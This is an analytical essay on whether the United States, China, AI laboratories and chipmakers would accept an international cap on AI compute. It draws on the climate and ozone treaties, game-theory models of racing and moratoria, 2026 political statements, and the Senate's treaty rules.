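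Chips and data centers resemble the oil fields. A cap's natural supporters are harder to identify, because an AI disaster would threaten everyone, including chip owners, and few people own something that only a cap would save. Workers whose jobs AI might replace come closest, but they are spread across many industries. On this theory, a cap would face concentrated opposition and have only diffuse support. The opposition would grow, since owners keep adding chips.

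Oil exporters show what such opposition can look like in treaty talks. Article 4.8 of the 1992 climate convention requires the parties to consider funding, insurance and technology transfer for countries that global warming would harm or that depend on income from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and other OPEC members have cited such clauses for decades to ask for help with revenue they would lose. The parties never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide almost everything by consensus, which lets a few exporters hold up the rest. Joanna Depledge, in *Striving for No* (2008), treats Saudi Arabia as an example of a state that joins a treaty to obstruct it.

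Oil exporters never obtained a fund to replace their lost oil income, but Saudi Arabia still joined the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. None of the three required it to cut oil production, which helps explain why it joined. A compute cap would directly limit the chips of the largest holder, the United States, so an American signature would be harder to get and would be a bigger commitment.

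The American government also depends less on AI chips than the Saudi government does on oil, which usually supplies more than half of Saudi government revenue. An equal ceiling would idle chips worth about $830 billion at 2025 prices, less than 3% of a year's American output. The $14 trillion loss in Bayesian Investor's model suggests that falling share prices are the greater political risk.

### Why DuPont supported limits

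The largest holders don't always resist limits. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and had long opposed regulating them. In 1986 it came out in favor of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

DuPont could afford this because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales. It had largely stopped researching substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and customers had no reason to switch. A worldwide limit would give customers a reason, and it would also bind European and Japanese competitors, unlike an earlier ban on CFCs in most spray cans that applied only in the United States. The substitutes were still years from the market in 1986, and the limit DuPont supported would create demand for them.

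Some AI companies could be in a similar position under a limit on training runs. A laboratory with a popular model could keep selling it while the limit stopped newcomers from training a better one. Chipmakers might gain if governments allowed only chips with built-in monitoring, because owners would then have to replace their existing chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with a registry of advanced chips and adding monitoring features to the hardware later.

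Under a falling limit on total capacity, cloud firms would have fewer chips to rent out each year and would depend on higher prices caused by scarcity to make up the difference. Their position would therefore depend heavily on the kind of cap, and a company might honestly support one kind and fight another.

### Four other reasons to refuse

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that the follower has more reason than the leader to resist a halt. In its model, a country weighs a mutual moratorium against racing ahead while its rival pauses. In an example where winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a country that wins by racing faces a 10% chance of disaster, the leader would win 80% of the time under the moratorium and 89% by breaking it. The follower's chances would rise from 20% to 33%.

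With these invented numbers, the leader prefers the moratorium as long as a disaster is at least as bad as losing. The follower prefers it only if a disaster is worth −3 or less, meaning it is at least three times as bad as winning is good. The leader gains less by cheating because it would probably win anyway.

The moratorium in this model keeps the leader ahead and idles no chips. An equal ceiling would end that lead and idle some chips, so the leader would be harder to persuade. A leader that refuses a limit may therefore be objecting to its particular terms rather than to limits in general.

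A government that believes in the danger may still think the other side would cheat. Barnett lists refusal of international inspections among the main political threats to restraint but rates it as reversible, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. If so, a refusal based on economic losses becomes harder to overcome the longer governments wait.

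**Disbelief in the risk.** *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival companies that could agree to slow down together. If the risk is too low compared with the gain from racing, no agreement holds, however quickly the companies detect cheating. At a moderate risk, an agreement can hold if they detect cheating soon enough, and at a high risk it can hold however long detection takes. In all three cases the companies could still all race, so a shared fear of disaster does not guarantee cooperation.

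States have accepted heavy burdens when they believed a danger was serious. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, attributes governments' willingness to admit international nuclear inspectors to their belief that nuclear war was a real danger. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments that thought AI was equally dangerous would care less about the price of chips.

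A cap based on present holdings would leave states with little compute permanently behind. Belfield's proposed agreement would deny advanced chips to any state that did not adopt certified safety rules. That gives states a reason to join, but the agreement could also look like a club of rich countries. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons.

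The parties to the ozone treaty used money to resolve a similar complaint. China and India used few CFCs in the 1980s but expected to build many more refrigerators, and both stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. Compute allowances for future growth could serve the same purpose, though they would weaken the cap. Small holders could also bargain as Ukraine did over the Soviet warheads on its territory.

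Suppliers have more power than most small holders. Belfield notes that each item on one nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. If a state with one of those suppliers refused to let inspectors count the supplier's output, the others could not replace it quickly.

### What Washington's record shows

American officials mostly talk about keeping the lead over China in AI. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the biggest AI risk for the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that when President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

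Trump also doubts the danger. In a call that month with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he said the United States must beat China and dismissed fears of AI taking over as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. He was more cautious in November, when he said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching, but in the same remarks he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. His statements could reflect disbelief, a wish to stay ahead or loyalty to an industry, and they don't show which matters most.

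Asset values play a part. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as an engine for the American stock market. The stock market motive concerns share prices more than what the chips cost, so a buyback at book value would not address it.

The US government's actions are better evidence of its priorities than its speeches. The H20 order, the export rule of November 2026 and Trump's threatened tax on overseas data centers all put American companies' income at risk to keep compute out of China or in the United States. A government concerned mainly with protecting the owners of AI assets would have done none of this. But the US government soon reopened H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue, so it does not always put the country's AI lead first.

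These examples all concern measures meant to increase the American lead, which a cap would shrink. Given these examples, the cost of idle chips alone is unlikely to stop Washington from signing. They don't show whether Washington would sign if China offered to pay, because nobody has made such an offer.

### What Beijing's record shows

Smaller holdings do not necessarily make a government easier to persuade. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slower pace of development, the Chinese foreign ministry criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee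 on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong in December that "development is paramount". Gao is an adviser, so his view may not be official policy.

Distrust explains part of this response. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls on China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes.

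China rejected a slowdown that would have left it behind. That is weak evidence of how it would respond to an equal ceiling, which would idle almost none of its chips and end the American lead. Mint reports that China's internet regulator has updated a safety framework that stresses the need to monitor whether AI could escape human control, so the government does not seem to dismiss the danger.

China would also lose more from a cap than its present holdings suggest. Its government wants AI to raise economic growth and national power, so its main loss would be chips it has not yet bought.

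The two governments agreed in September to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the text. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Both versions cover risks, benefits and incidents, but not limits. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. He said Trump and Xi agreed at the summit that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the summit includes this.

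All of these steps are easy to take because they idle no chips and require no inspections. They show that both governments worry about accidents, but not that either would accept a loss to prevent them. They could still reduce distrust, which would help a later agreement.

### Laboratories that ask for a slower pace

Amodei called for slower development when his company already had more than $500 billion of compute commitments, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. This suggests that sunk investment does not decide a company's position.

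Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to training, research and internal use. If all laboratories slowed down and did less of this, Anthropic could use more of its machines to serve waiting customers, which could improve its finances. A falling cap on total compute would instead hurt its finances by stopping it from using machines it had promised to pay for.

Anthropic also has a strategic argument against giving up compute. Its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, urges the United States to defend its advantage in chips and lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argues that safety talks with China are likely to go best when the American lead is large. A cap with equal ceilings would remove the American advantage. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors are short of chips, and the paper alone doesn't show how much its position reflects that interest rather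 than concern about authoritarian states.

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump on outside audits and internal controls. The signatures show that the companies accept oversight that leaves their chips running, but they aren't evidence that the companies would support anything more expensive.

Chipmakers have the clearest financial reason to resist falling compute caps. An NDTV Profit headline reported that shares in Micron, Intel, AMD and SanDisk fell by up to 7% after the laboratories called for a slowdown. One day's trading reflects investors' fears but doesn't show what the companies would do. Nvidia's influence is easier to see. The National reports that Huang returned as chief executive in November after Trump intervened, and that Huang estimates Nvidia receives about 40% of the large cloud companies' capital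 spending.

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already do against regulation, and thinks that people who believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI are more likely to run these companies. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a falling cap, so there is no public fight over one to study yet. Companies' positions on weaker rules are poor evidence of how they would respond to a cap, because a firm may support a rule that costs it a few percent of its revenue but oppose a cap that idles most of its chips.

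### The Senate and the new Congress

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the U.S. senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 senators from as few as 17 states can defeat it. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from cuts or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate for approval. The resolution combined two objections, so its sponsors did not have to say which mattered more. A compute treaty that idled far more American chips than Chinese ones would invite the same objections.

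A president could instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by simple majorities, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. The president could also sign some agreements without a vote, as with the September dialogue, though Congress would still have to approve any compensation.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and their leading proposals are safety standards, independent testing and incident reports, according to the Associated Press. The strictest bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes plans for a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill would halt systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists and permanently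 ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. For chip owners, the halt would work like a limit on training runs.

The bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. It would bind only the United States, and critics would say it hands the lead to China. Its sponsors put the danger above both the lead and the industry's losses, but it's unclear whether a majority of legislators does. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the two parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

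Public opinion favors some limits. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans think AI has developed too fast. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. The many local measures against data centers that passed the same day are weaker evidence. Landes attributes them mainly to the same local complaints that drove the moratoria, so a senator could be wrong to read them as support for a treaty.

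Crowell & Moring also expects that Congress may restrict chip exports before the new members arrive. Like the H20 order, this would reduce Nvidia's sales to protect the American lead. Legislators seem more willing to impose losses on the industry when the measure hurts China than when both countries would share the losses.

### Consent at every step

A falling cap gives veto players more chances to object than a single cut does. If every reduction needs fresh approval, any one veto player can stop the next. Under the MIRI draft, the director's emergency changes need such approval to last. If the treaty instead sets all the reductions in advance, they continue unless everyone agrees to stop them, and a state that regrets signing has to leave the treaty to avoid them.

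Adding members to the governing council would protect supplier states and small holders but also add vetoes. Scher and colleagues want to keep few parties in charge so the agreement can respond quickly, though they expect to admit other states with particular power over AI development.

Finke warns that a fixed end date would give interested parties a date to focus their lobbying on, and that companies confident of expiry would prepare to expand. Finke would let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so that a signatory has time to stay ahead if an outsider begins building a rival data center. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice. Easier withdrawal makes signing less risky for a doubtful state, but it could lower or raise the price chip owners would accept for their machines, depending on whether they expect the agreement to last.

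Leaving a compute treaty would also require fewer people than joining one. The United States could need the votes of 67 senators to join, but a president could withdraw without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia.
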